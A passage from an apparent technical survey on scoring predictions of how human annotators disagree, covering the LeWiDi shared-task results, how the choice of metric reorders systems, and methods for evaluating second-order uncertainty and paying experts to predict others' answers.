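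Existing data could show how much this bias matters. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, and DICES-350 has at least 104. A researcher could score a range of systems against all the votes, then score them again against random panels of three, five and ten people drawn from the same data. The test should include copies of each system with its confidence turned up or down, because a score that favors the median is most likely to misrank those. If Manhattan distance ranks the same system first on small panels as on full ones about as reliably as the Brier score does, its readability may justify the bias. If the overconfident copies keep winning on small panels and losing on full ones, competitions with few votes per item should use a score divergence instead.

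## Whether the choice of score changes which system wins

Two scores can rank the same imperfect systems differently even with unlimited votes. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the LeWiDi (Learning with Disagreements) competitions.

### The 2021 and 2023 competitions

*SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first edition of the shared task, which covered five datasets of text and images. The organisers scored systems using cross-entropy with the soft label and F1, a measure related to accuracy that balances missed labels against false alarms and needs a single correct answer for each item. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted predictions.

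The two scores ranked the systems differently, even with so few to compare. On photographs of outdoor scenes in eight categories, a baseline trained on majority labels had a higher F1 than the entrant (0.806 against 0.784) but a much worse cross-entropy (2.833 against 1.769). Giving all eight categories equal probability would have scored 2.08, assuming natural logarithms, so the baseline named the scene well but predicted the votes worse than a uniform guess.

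The second edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, was far more popular, with over 130 groups registering and about 30 submitting predictions (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023). In all four datasets, annotators answered yes/no questions about hateful, sexist, abusive or offensive text. Cross-entropy was the main score, and F1 was reported for comparison.

The F1 and cross-entropy rankings were broadly similar, with some large exceptions. On ArMIS, a set of Arabic tweets that three people each labelled as sexist or not, the two teams with the highest F1 tied for 14th place on cross-entropy. On the items annotators disagreed about most, the top answers of the 14 best systems were wrong 46% of the time, and F1 and cross-entropy were only weakly correlated. This is partly unavoidable, because the organisers picked the "correct" label at random when the votes were tied.

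### Cross-entropy and Manhattan distance on the same tweets

The ArMIS results also show how cross-entropy and Manhattan distance can rank systems differently. The organisers' baseline always predicted the more common label with certainty, and its cross-entropy was 8.908. If the organisers replaced zeros with 10⁻¹², as the examples in Rizzi and colleagues imply, each vote for the other label scored 27.6, so about 32% of the votes were for that label. All three annotators agreed on 65% of the tweets. If the test set had the same rate of agreement, these figures are enough to compare the baseline with a system that always predicts an even split.

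| Prediction for every tweet | Cross-entropy | Brier divergence | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Certain of the more common label | 8.908 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The even split scores better on cross-entropy and the Brier score, while the system that rules out an answer given by nearly a third of annotators scores better on Manhattan distance. Neither prediction uses the text of the tweet, but the comparison is fairly realistic, because five teams had a cross-entropy between 0.666 and 0.689 on this dataset, barely better than an even split.

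### Re-ranking the 2023 entries

Rizzi and colleagues recalculated the 2023 rankings with other measures. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Measures compared | Teams whose rank changed | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and Manhattan | 79% | 2.1 places |
| Cross-entropy and Jensen–Shannon | 75% | 2.0 places |
| Cross-entropy and Euclidean | 73% | 2.0 places |
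| Jensen–Shannon and Euclidean | 23% | 0.4 places |
| Manhattan and Jensen–Shannon | 21% | 0.4 places |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 2% | 0.1 places |

The choice of score matters, but an average move of two places is modest when about 25 entries compete on each dataset. Ranks can also change without any two teams swapping order, because Rizzi and colleagues gave teams the same rank when a statistical test found no difference between them. For example, if three teams tie for first under one measure and another measure separates them, their ranks go from 1, 1, 1 to 1, 2, 3, so two teams change rank. The published figures don't distinguish these changes from reversals.

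On these yes/no datasets, Manhattan distance is a constant multiple of Euclidean distance, so the two should rank systems identically. The remaining 2% is probably due to rounding.

The three distances all differ from cross-entropy in two ways, since they are bounded and don't reliably favor honest predictions when panels are small. Their agreement therefore shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence against cross-entropy. The rankings may have changed because a few predictions near zero no longer dominated the average, or because the distances favor different predictions even when no system predicts zero. The Brier score would help to separate these explanations because it is strictly proper and bounded, but Rizzi and colleagues did not include it. If the Brier ranking were close to the Manhattan ranking, extreme predictions would be the likely cause of the change.

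When two scores rank the systems differently, the difference also doesn't show which ranking is right. That would require independent evidence of which systems best predict how annotators will disagree, and a second score computed from the same few votes doesn't provide it.

### The 2025 competition

By 2025 the organisers had dropped cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues describe four datasets, two of them with ratings.

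| Dataset | Question for annotators | Items | Votes per item | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Is this reply ironic? (nine languages) | 18,778 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average | Manhattan |
| VariErr NLI | Does the first text imply the second, contradict it or neither? | 500 | 1 to 6, about 4 on average | Manhattan, averaged over labels |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic is this response, from 1 to 6? | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | Wasserstein |
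| Paraphrase Detection | How close in meaning are these questions, from −5 to 5? | 500 | 4 | Wasserstein |

Teams could predict the soft label for each item, each annotator's individual answer, or both. The organisers counted 15 teams, although their soft-label leaderboard lists 13 teams and two baselines. One baseline predicted at random, and the other always predicted the most frequent distribution in the training data. The next table shows the main soft-label results. Lower scores are better.

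| System | Irony | Inference | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.449 | 0.746 | 1.200 | 1.5 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.382 | 0.792 | 1.120 | 2.75 |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.233 | 0.835 | 0.983 | 3 |
| McMaster | 0.439 | 0.638 | 0.803 | 1.605 | 4.25 |
| PromotionGo | 0.428 | – | – | – | 7 |
| Most frequent distribution | 0.518 | 0.595 | 1.170 | 3.231 | 7.25 |
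| Random | 0.687 | 0.676 | 1.543 | 3.350 | 9.5 |

Opt-ICL's distance of 0.422 on irony means its predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the most frequent distribution. Much of that error may be sampling noise. If a post gets five independent votes and its true share is between 50% and 80%, predicting that share exactly would still give an expected distance of 0.26 to 0.38. A system could do better only by using information about which annotators voted.

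The three leading teams did use such information to predict what each annotator would say, then combined the predictions into a soft label. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa showed a large language model examples of how the same person had labelled other items, while twinhter trained a smaller model on text-annotator pairs. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that combining individual predictions this way gave competitive soft labels.

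This strategy might do much worse under cross-entropy. Suppose a system predicts "ironic" for each of five annotators. If one annotator says "not ironic", the Manhattan distance is 0.4, but the cross-entropy is infinite, or 5.5 if zeros are replaced by 10⁻¹². A team that combined probabilities instead of single answers would avoid this. The leaderboard gives only the new measures, so it can't be used to work out how much the change of measure helped each team.

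The ranking also differed between the two tasks. On irony, DeMeVa tied for sixth place at predicting soft labels and for second at predicting individual answers. Only Opt-ICL predicted individual answers significantly better than the baseline that always chose the most frequent label. Its error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for the baseline.

### Ties and average ranks

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) quotes the organisers' method for deciding ties. On each dataset, the organisers compared the leading system with each of the others in turn, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Systems shared the leader's rank until one was significantly worse. That system then became the leader of the next group, and the process started again.

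The small datasets produced ties between entries with different scores. Paraphrase Detection had about 50 test items, and scores of 0.983, 1.120 and 1.200 tied for first. Both baselines tied for seventh with three other entries.

The test also has a problem that a better score would not fix. It takes the difference between two systems' scores on each item, ranks these differences by size, and compares the total ranks of the items each system won. A strictly proper score guarantees that the true distribution has the best average score, but a test based on ranks largely ignores how big the differences are.

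Suppose that on every item, 95% of people would give the same answer, and that each item has five votes. One system predicts 95% and another predicts 100%. The first has the better (lower) expected Brier divergence, 0.019 against 0.024. But 77% of panels are unanimous for the common answer, and on these the overconfident system scores slightly better. It gets about 60% of the rank total, so with enough items it would be significantly better on the rank test. A competition that adopts a strictly proper score should therefore test the difference in averages, for example by resampling the items.

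Averaging ranks across datasets adds another arbitrary element. An entry called aadisanghani has exactly the same scores as McMaster on sarcasm and irony, in both tasks. If we remove it as a probable duplicate, the teams below it on those datasets move up one place. DeMeVa and twinhter then tie for second overall, with an average rank of 2.5 each, although their predictions and scores haven't changed.

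### Training a system for the score

PromotionGo entered only the irony task and tied for first place with Opt-ICL. Huang, Abeynayake and Cui (2025), in *PromotionGo at LeWiDi-2025*, compared three training losses: cross-entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and absolute error. Absolute error worked best with the Manhattan measure. Cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence differ only by an amount that the model can't change, so the comparison is effectively between two losses.

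Matching the loss to the measure would improve the score even if the system learned nothing more about the annotators, because absolute error favors the median vote share over the average. The PromotionGo team also enlarged its training data by swapping words, rephrasing texts and translating them into other languages and back, and it averaged the predictions of several models. Both steps consistently improved results. Scoring the same predictions with the Brier score would show how much of the advantage was specific to Manhattan distance.

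Matching the loss to the measure was not enough to win. *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes another system whose developers redesigned its losses to fit the competition's measures. The system came ninth on both irony and sarcasm, behind the baseline that used the most frequent distribution.

### Five models under several measures

*NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) tested the effect of the measure more directly. The study compared five models that differed only in how they represented each annotator: by ID, demographic details, pattern of past answers, or that pattern combined with either of the others. It scored predictions of individual answers by error rate, F1 and *ROC-AUC*. For irony, ROC-AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen "ironic" answer as more likely to be ironic than a randomly chosen "not ironic" one, so guessing gives 50%.

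| Annotator representation (irony) | Error rate, development set | Error rate, test set | F1 | ROC-AUC | Manhattan distance, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.323 | 0.322 | 32.5 | 52.7 | 0.519 |
| Demographics | 0.330 | 0.322 | 34.6 | 60.4 | 0.510 |
| Past answers | 0.324 | 0.323 | 38.0 | 60.2 | 0.508 |
| Past answers and ID | 0.324 | 0.336 | 36.8 | 60.6 | 0.533 |
| Past answers and demographics | 0.318 | 0.353 | 39.1 | 61.8 | 0.538 |

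No model was best on every measure across the four datasets. Sarumi and colleagues conclude that a model's rank depends on the measure, and the table partly supports this. The model that used only IDs tied for the lowest error rate on the test set, but its ROC-AUC was close to chance. When most answers are "not ironic", a model can keep its error rate low by nearly always predicting that answer, but the problem shows up in its F1 and ROC-AUC.

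However, the last row shows that the choice of data can matter as much as the choice of measure. The model that combined past answers with demographics had the lowest error rate on the development set and the highest on the test set. Sarumi and colleagues describe it as the most consistent model on irony, but that is true only on the development set. They did not test the differences for statistical significance, and many are small enough to be due to chance.

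Their additional measures cover only individual answers. The study reports neither calibration nor a strictly proper score for the soft labels, so it can't show whether a model that does well on Manhattan distance also accurately predicts the share of annotators who chose each label. *PERSEVAL* (2025), a framework for evaluating predictions of individual annotators, breaks results down by text, annotator and demographic trait. That could show whether a good average hides poor predictions for some groups, but not whether the predicted shares are right.

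### Choosing an automated judge

The same problem arises when a developer chooses a language model to rate other systems' outputs by how closely its ratings match people's. Suppose people split 70/30 in favor of "offensive" on half the comments in a test and 30/70 on the other half. Judge A always puts 100% on one answer, and picks the majority's answer for 90% of the comments. Judge B always predicts a 70/30 split in one direction or the other, and favors the majority's answer for only 80%.

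| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 90% | 80% |
| Average Brier divergence | 0.26 | 0.064 |
| Average Manhattan distance | 0.68 | 0.16 |

Judge A is the better choice for someone who needs only the majority's verdict. But a platform that wants to flag every comment that at least a quarter of people would find offensive would do better with Judge B. All the comments in this test meet that threshold, and Judge B flags every one because it never predicts a share below 30%, while Judge A misses half. Manhattan distance and the Brier score both favor Judge B here, but choosing by accuracy would give the platform the wrong judge.

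### A test that could settle the matter

The easiest next step, which requires no new votes, is to score the 2023 and 2025 submissions with the Brier score, the log score and, for ratings, the ranked probability score. The organisers could then count how often two teams swap places, excluding changes that come only from ties. Varying the log score's clipping constant would also show how much of the 79% comes from predictions close to zero.

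A stronger test would score the same submissions against many new annotators. For example, the organisers could collect 100 new votes on each of 300 irony posts. That is 30,000 votes, about a third of the number already in the dataset. Comparing each measure's ranking of the submissions on the original five or so votes per post with its ranking on the new votes would show how much small panels distort the ranking.

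The new annotators should include people whose labels were not used to build the systems. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in the 2025 test sets also appeared in the training or development data. A system could do well by learning the habits of those particular people. That is useful if the same people will label future items, but it is weak evidence that the system can predict how the wider population would label them. The overlap is extreme in the two small datasets, where the same four people labelled everything. The comparison should use votes from old and new annotators on the same posts, so that the effect of changing the people isn't mistaken for an effect of panel size.

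If the measures still rank the systems differently with 100 votes per item, small samples are no longer a plausible explanation. The remaining difference would come from how the measures weight errors, such as one large error against several moderate ones. More votes can't settle which errors matter more, but replaying real moderation decisions with each system's predictions could help.

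## Whether a system can be scored on its uncertainty about the disagreement

All the scores so far grade a single predicted split for each item, which doesn't show how certain the system is about that split. A system might predict 0.7 for a comment because it has learned from thousands of similar comments that 70% of people object to them. It might also predict 0.7 from so little evidence that the true share could easily be 40% or 90%.

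A *second-order prediction* shows the difference because it is a probability distribution over the possible shares. For yes/no questions, it is often a *Beta distribution*, whose two parameters work roughly like counts of yes and no votes. Someone who starts out thinking every share is equally likely and then sees six "offensive" votes and two "not offensive" votes should end up with Beta(7,3). This distribution has an average of 0.7, with 90% of its probability between 0.45 and 0.90. Beta(700,300) has the same average, but almost all its probability is between 0.65 and 0.75.

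### Why developers want second-order predictions

Researchers who train models to make these predictions distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* would remain even if we knew the true shares. For example, nobody can be sure what a random annotator will say about the 70/30 comment, even knowing the split. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the true shares, and more information can reduce it.

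Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, in which case a better model wouldn't help. Or the scan may clearly show whether a cast is needed, but the model can't tell which, in which case a doctor could settle the matter by looking at it.

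The same distinction would help a platform decide where to spend its annotation budget. Suppose it hides comments that more than half of readers would find offensive. If the platform is certain the share is 70%, more votes are a waste of money. Under Beta(7,3), there is a 9% chance that the share is below half, which would make hiding the comment a mistake, so a few more votes may be worth buying.

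*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) describes how any proper scoring rule can split the uncertainty in a second-order prediction into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For example, a Beta(7,3) prediction for the share has a mean of 0.7, and the Brier score's entropy at that mean is 0.42. The average entropy over shares drawn from Beta(7,3) is 0.382, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.038 is the epistemic part, and it would be zero for a fixed prediction of 0.7. These numbers summarise the prediction but don't measure its accuracy.

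One popular approach, *evidential deep learning*, trains a network to output the parameters of the Beta distribution directly, or of the Dirichlet distribution when there are more than two labels. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, notes that, unlike Bayesian methods, this doesn't require specifying a probability distribution over the network's own parameters. But it needs a loss that rewards the network for reporting the right amount of uncertainty.

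### Why one vote per item cannot reveal the spread

An evaluator with only one vote per comment cannot estimate how much comments vary in the share of annotators who would call them offensive, and therefore cannot estimate the noise floor. A random vote is "offensive" with probability 0.7 whether the shares follow a Beta(7,3) distribution or all equal 0.7.

No choice of score gets around this. Let L(Q, y) be the penalty for a second-order prediction Q when the annotator gives label y. Someone who believes Beta(7,3) and reports Q expects a penalty of

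0.7 × L(Q, offensive) + 0.3 × L(Q, not offensive)

Someone whose belief about the share is Beta(7,3) and someone certain that it is 0.7 expect the same penalty for any given report. A strictly proper rule would have to give the first person a lower expected penalty for reporting Beta(7,3) and the second a lower one for reporting a fixed 0.7. No rule can do both, because both people are comparing the same two expected penalties.

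Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, put the question in formal terms. They define the expected penalty of reporting Q̂ when the belief is Q as

S₂(Q̂, Q) = the average of L(Q̂, y), with a share p drawn from Q and a label y drawn from p

Each item has only one true share, so the definitions of proper and strictly proper carry over with the system's belief Q replacing the true distribution. The average score depends on Q only through its mean, so no rule can be strictly proper.

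Their main theorem on classification is the stronger claim that a rule cannot even be proper if either of two conditions holds. One condition is that the score is almost continuous and gives a lower penalty exactly when the prediction's average probability for the observed label is higher. According to the proof, someone who gives a label a small enough chance would do better by reporting that the label never occurs.

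This part of the theorem, as printed in the January 2023 preprint, is too strong. A counterexample is the ordinary Brier score applied to the average of a second-order prediction. With two labels, this score meets the condition, and it is proper because the Brier score is. The proof fails because its threshold for "small enough" depends on the honest report. If that report gives the label an average chance of q, the threshold under the Brier score is q/2, and q is never below q/2. Proper second-order rules therefore exist, but they reward only the right average, regardless of the spread.

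The other condition covers scores that sometimes favor a prediction with a lower average probability for the observed label. With two labels, it implies that one prediction gets a lower penalty than another whichever label the annotator gives, so nobody would have a reason to report the one with the higher penalty. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their two conditions don't cover every score, though for strict propriety the argument from the mean does.

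In a related result, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that no real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts that give a range of probabilities, such as 40% to 90%, instead of a distribution.

### What the training losses reward instead

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined what several existing losses for second-order predictions encourage. They call a loss *appropriate* if it encourages the reported uncertainty to shrink on average as the number of observed labels grows, and the prediction to settle on the true share in the limit.

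The simplest loss draws shares from the second-order prediction, scores each with an ordinary rule, and averages the scores. For the 70/30 comment, shares drawn from Beta(7,3) get an average Brier penalty of 0.458, while a fixed prediction of 0.7 gets 0.42. The extra 0.038 is a penalty for expressing uncertainty about the share. Bengs and colleagues prove that under any convex rule, including the Brier and log scores, the prediction that minimises this loss puts all its probability on one share, even after only a few votes. They compare this to a fault in scoring first-order predictions, where rewarding a system for its expected agreement pushes it towards certainty about the label.

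To counter the pull towards certainty, developers add a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution over shares, multiplied by a weight λ that they choose. Evidential networks and a related method, Posterior Networks, use essentially this loss.

The reported uncertainty then depends on λ. Suppose a system has seen unlimited votes on comments that all split 70/30, so it has nothing left to learn. If the loss combines the log score with this penalty on every vote, the best prediction is Beta(1 + 0.7/λ, 1 + 0.3/λ).

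| Weight λ | Best prediction | Average share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.7, 1.3) | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | Beta(71, 31) | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The formula doesn't include the number of votes. In effect, 1/λ takes its place, so the system reports the same uncertainty after a million votes as after ten with the same split. Unless λ is very small, the penalty also pulls the average towards one half.

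Bengs and colleagues prove that the loss is not appropriate if λ is too large, because the prediction never settles on the true share, or if λ is too small, because the prediction is always certain. The loss might still be appropriate for a range of values in between, but the researchers expect tighter proofs to narrow that range.

They also ran a simulation with the Brier score, measuring spread on a scale from 0 for a single share to 9.97 for the uniform distribution. When the population was evenly split, 100 votes with λ = 1 gave a spread of 8.19, and so did 1,000 votes with λ = 10. These figures fit a loss that applies the penalty once to the whole sample, whereas their formula applies it to every vote. If the penalty is applied once, the spread does shrink as votes accumulate, but making λ ten times larger has the same effect on the spread as discarding nine-tenths of the votes.

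The loss gives a sensible answer when it uses the log score, λ = 1 and a single penalty for the whole sample. The best prediction is then the Bayesian posterior, so six "offensive" votes and two others produce Beta(7,3). But a network rarely sees the same comment eight times. Its prediction therefore depends on how far it treats votes on other comments as evidence about this one, and the loss doesn't test that. Bengs and colleagues point out that a developer could lower λ as the data grow, but the developer would then be setting the uncertainty by hand. They conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian, with a prior that affects how much uncertainty the system reports.

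### Later attempts to check the spread

An alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), a position paper, distinguishes five sources of such uncertainty. According to Hoarau's summary, it argues that current methods miss the bias shared by all versions of a model. If eight networks all predict 0.9 for the 70/30 comment, their agreement suggests near-certainty, even though the prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

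Hoarau proposes a test called *epistemic calibration*. A system passes if, among all items that receive the same second-order prediction, the frequency of yes labels equals the prediction's average. Hoarau proves that this happens exactly when the variance the system reports equals the average squared distance between the observed frequency and shares of yes labels drawn from the prediction.

Subtracting a prediction's reported variance from its average squared distance to the observed frequency gives an error that does not depend on the variance. If the prediction has mean m and variance v, and the observed frequency is r, the average squared distance is v + (r − m)², so subtracting v leaves only (r − m)². Suppose 60% of labels in a group are "offensive". For Beta(7,3), the distance is 0.0291 and the variance is 0.0191, so the error is 0.01. For a fixed prediction of 0.7, the distance is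 0.01 and the variance is zero, so the error is also 0.01.

The test can still find errors that ordinary calibration misses. A system might be right on average over all the comments for which it predicts 0.7, but too high on those with a wide spread and too low on the rest. Hoarau also proves that if a system is epistemically calibrated, its spread gives no information about the label beyond what the average gives, which is consistent with the limit on single votes.

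Hoarau's experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. Two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well, and random forests had the largest errors among the methods suited to the test. If the predictions are grouped finely enough, such rankings reflect only how accurate the averages are.

### Scoring several votes together

According to Bengs and colleagues, the problem arises because the prediction is about shares but the data consist of single labels. They argue that a sample of shares cannot exist even in principle, because each item has only one share. Annotation teams can partly get around this by asking several people about the same comment, because the pattern of answers across many comments depends on how much the shares vary.

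| Two votes on the same comment | Every share is 0.7 | Shares follow Beta(7,3) | 70% of comments offend everyone, 30% offend nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "offensive" | 0.490 | 0.509 | 0.700 |
| One of each | 0.420 | 0.382 | 0 |
| Both "not offensive" | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.300 |

In every column, a single vote is "offensive" with probability 0.7, but the probability that two people both say "offensive" differs. It is the average of the squared share, which equals 0.7² plus the variance of the share. For Beta(7,3) the variance is 0.019, so the probability is 0.509, compared with 0.490 when the share is exactly 0.7.

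An evaluator can treat the three possible results for a pair of annotators (neither, one or both say "offensive") as three labels and apply any strictly proper rule to them. The best prediction for the pair then gives the correct average and variance. A simpler option is to ask the system for the chance that one person says "offensive" and the chance that two people both do, and to compute a Brier score for each.

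To be scored on its uncertainty about the disagreement, a system has to predict the votes as a set. Collecting several votes and averaging the penalties for each one isn't enough, because the expected value of that average depends only on the mean share, however many people vote.

More votes per comment give more information about the distribution. The chance that i people all say "offensive" is the average of the share's ith power, known as the ith *moment*. With k votes per comment, the frequencies of the possible results determine the first k moments and nothing else. For example, a distribution in which half the comments have a share of 0.562 and half have 0.838 has the same average and variance as Beta(7,3), so pairs of votes can't distinguish the two distributions. Three votes can, but the difference is small. The probability that all three are "offensive" is 0.383 under the two-value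 distribution and 0.382 under Beta(7,3).

The differences in score are small, so the test needs a lot of data. If the shares follow Beta(7,3), predicting that distribution beats predicting a fixed 0.7 by only 0.004 per comment on the log score for pairs. Separating the two predictions by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comments with two votes each (4,000 votes), but only about 270 comments with five votes each (fewer than 1,400 votes). When comparing two fixed predictions, the total number of votes is mainly what matters, but testing the spread takes fewer votes if they are concentrated on fewer comments.

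Joint scoring also assumes that the people who label a comment answer independently, an assumption ordinary scoring doesn't need. Suppose every comment splits 70/30, but the second annotator copies the first annotator's label one time in 11. The pairs then have exactly the probabilities in the Beta(7,3) column. A strictly proper score would reward a system for predicting that the split varies between comments, when the pattern actually comes from one annotator copying the other.

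### Predicting pairs of labels

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a training method. It compares a model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. Peeking doesn't help a student who already knows the material, so if a model's prediction changes when it is given one answer, the model lacked relevant information.

Their model predicts one annotator's label and then a second annotator's label given the first. A system certain of a 70/30 split predicts 0.7 both times. A system that believes Beta(7,3) starts at 0.7 and moves to 8/11, or 0.727, after seeing one "offensive" vote. The variance follows from these two numbers:

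0.7 × (0.727 − 0.7) = 0.019

Johnson and colleagues call a system *second-order calibrated* if the inputs can be grouped so that, for each group, the system reports the average of the true shares and how much they vary. They prove that a system meets this standard if and only if it makes calibrated predictions of pairs of labels. Developers can therefore train for it by applying the ordinary log score to those pairs.

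They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, whose photographs have about 50 human votes each. They first trained the models on a related set with three votes per image, then used half of CIFAR-10H's 10,000 images for further training and tuning and the other half for testing. The models had to predict the share of people choosing each of the ten labels. The table compares each method's predicted variance with the actual squared error of its predicted shares. The last column measures the mismatch within groups of similar predictions. All figures are sums over the ten labels.

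| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Calibration error of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume each image has one certain label | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Eight separate networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| SNGP, its own variance estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
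| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

The most informative comparison is between the two rows for SNGP, a network that approximates a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model with its own estimate of uncertainty. Both rows have the same actual error and the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators' shares, 0.15. Training on pairs improved the estimate of the variance without making the predicted shares worse. The other methods also saw two votes per image but treated them as separate examples, which discards the information about spread.

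The result for evidential learning is harder to interpret because the method did poorly at more than estimating uncertainty. Its predicted shares were also much worse than those of the other methods.

In a harder version of the task, Johnson and colleagues added categories and scrambled the middle of each image. The squared error of the eight networks rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but their predicted variance stayed at 0.014 because they all lacked the same information and still made similar predictions. SNGP trained on pairs predicted a variance of 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150.

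The average and variance constrain the true share only loosely. If the pair predictions are calibrated, the true share is within √(v/β) of the predicted one for at least a fraction 1 − β of the items with variance v. With a predicted share of 0.7 and a variance of 0.019, the range that covers at least 90% of items is 0.26 to 1. The full Beta(7,3) distribution would narrow it to 0.45 to 0.90, but two votes per item can't confirm that the distribution has this shape.

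### From pairs to larger panels

Ahdritz and colleagues extended the approach to any number of votes. They call a system *higher-order calibrated* if the true shares follow the predicted distribution among all items that receive the same second-order prediction. If such a system predicts Beta(7,3) for a thousand comments, about 900 of them should have true shares between 0.45 and 0.90.

Nobody can check this directly, because nobody observes the true shares. With k votes per item, an evaluator can check a weaker version by comparing the predicted distribution of panel results with the observed one. This version gives accurate estimates of the first k moments and approaches the full standard as panels grow. For two labels, the average error in the shares, beyond any error in predicting the panel results, is guaranteed to be at most 1/(2√k), which is 22 percentage points with five votes and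 five points with 100.

The guarantee is weak for small panels because it treats each panel's noisy vote share as the true share. Using the moments avoids this, since they can be recovered exactly from the distribution of panel results.

Two votes per comment are enough to estimate the average aleatoric uncertainty of a group of comments, if it is measured by Brier entropy. The Brier entropy of a yes/no comment, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that two random annotators disagree about it, so an evaluator only has to count how often pairs of annotators disagree. For Beta(7,3) this average is 0.382, the middle entry in the table of pairs. Shannon entropy needs larger panels because it has no exact estimate from a few votes.

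Ahdritz and colleagues also describe a way to add second-order predictions to a system after training. The developer groups items that receive similar ordinary predictions, collects a panel's votes on many items from each group, and uses the observed vote shares as the second-order prediction for that group. Their theorem shows that, with two labels, about 1,430 five-vote panels per group are enough for 95% confidence that the result is within 0.1, in Manhattan distance, of the true distribution of panel results. The number of panels needed grows quickly with the number of labels, and the same formula gives about 278,000 for ten labels. These figures are for the worst case, so fewer panels may be enough in practice.

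The method was tested on CIFAR-10H with an image classifier, using half the images for calibration and the other half for testing. The images were sorted into 100 groups by predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it. Estimates of annotator disagreement were more accurate with larger panels, and improved significantly beyond two votes.

The images that ranked highest for each kind of uncertainty were mostly what one would hope for. The mainly epistemic ones tended to show objects from unusual angles or in tight close-up. People recognised these objects easily, so a better model could too. The mainly aleatoric ones were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that divided the annotators. A few, including one of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear but still divided them.

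### What the spread describes

For the 70/30 comment alone, a fixed prediction of 0.7 has a better expected score than Beta(7,3), no matter how many people vote, because a single comment has only one true share. Beta(7,3) can score better only across a set of comments whose true shares differ in ways the system did not predict.

Joint scoring therefore rewards a system for reporting the variation among items it cannot tell apart. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A model may predict heads with probability 50% because it has identified a coin as fair, or because it cannot distinguish coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails. The model should report zero variance in the first case and positive variance in the second, even though each biased coin has a fixed probability of landing heads.

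The correct spread for a comment depends partly on what the system reads, so two systems can report different spreads and both be right. Suppose one reads only the comment and the other also reads the conversation around it. The first may not distinguish a joke between friends from a real insult, and so correctly report a wide spread for both. The second can tell them apart, so it should report a narrow spread for each, around different averages.

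Calibration alone doesn't show which system is more useful. A system can be perfectly higher-order calibrated by giving every comment the same second-order prediction, the distribution of shares across the whole dataset. A strictly proper score on the joint votes favors the system that uses the conversation, because its predictions for each panel are closer to the truth.

The guarantees also hold only on average over items like those in the test. If a platform starts receiving comments in a new slang, the system may put them in a group where they don't belong and report a narrow spread around the wrong share. Votes on the old comments cannot reveal this, so the platform would have to collect several votes on each comment in a sample of the new ones.

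## Paying experts to predict what other experts will say

When researchers want expert opinion on a question that no available fact can settle, such as how offensive a comment is or how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, they can't reward experts for being right. Some instead pay experts for predicting what other experts will say. Unlike a trained model, a person who earns money from a prediction may have a reason to misreport it.

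### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a payment scheme for such questions, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. For the prediction, the respondent receives

−Σ_y s_y log(s_y / q_y)

where q_y is the predicted share for answer y and s_y is the actual share. This is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it ranks predictions exactly as the log score does when applied to a soft label.

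Suppose 100 moderators judge a comment and 70 call it offensive. With natural logarithms, a moderator who predicted 70% receives 0, one who predicted 60% receives −0.022, and one who predicted 90% receives −0.154. The organiser can add a fixed fee so that most people still earn something.

An answer that nobody gives adds zero to the sum. When all 100 moderators say "offensive", a prediction that 90% would therefore scores ln 0.9, or −0.105. As with the log score, predicting zero for an answer that someone gives makes the loss infinite, so the organiser has to set a minimum prediction for every answer, such as 1%.

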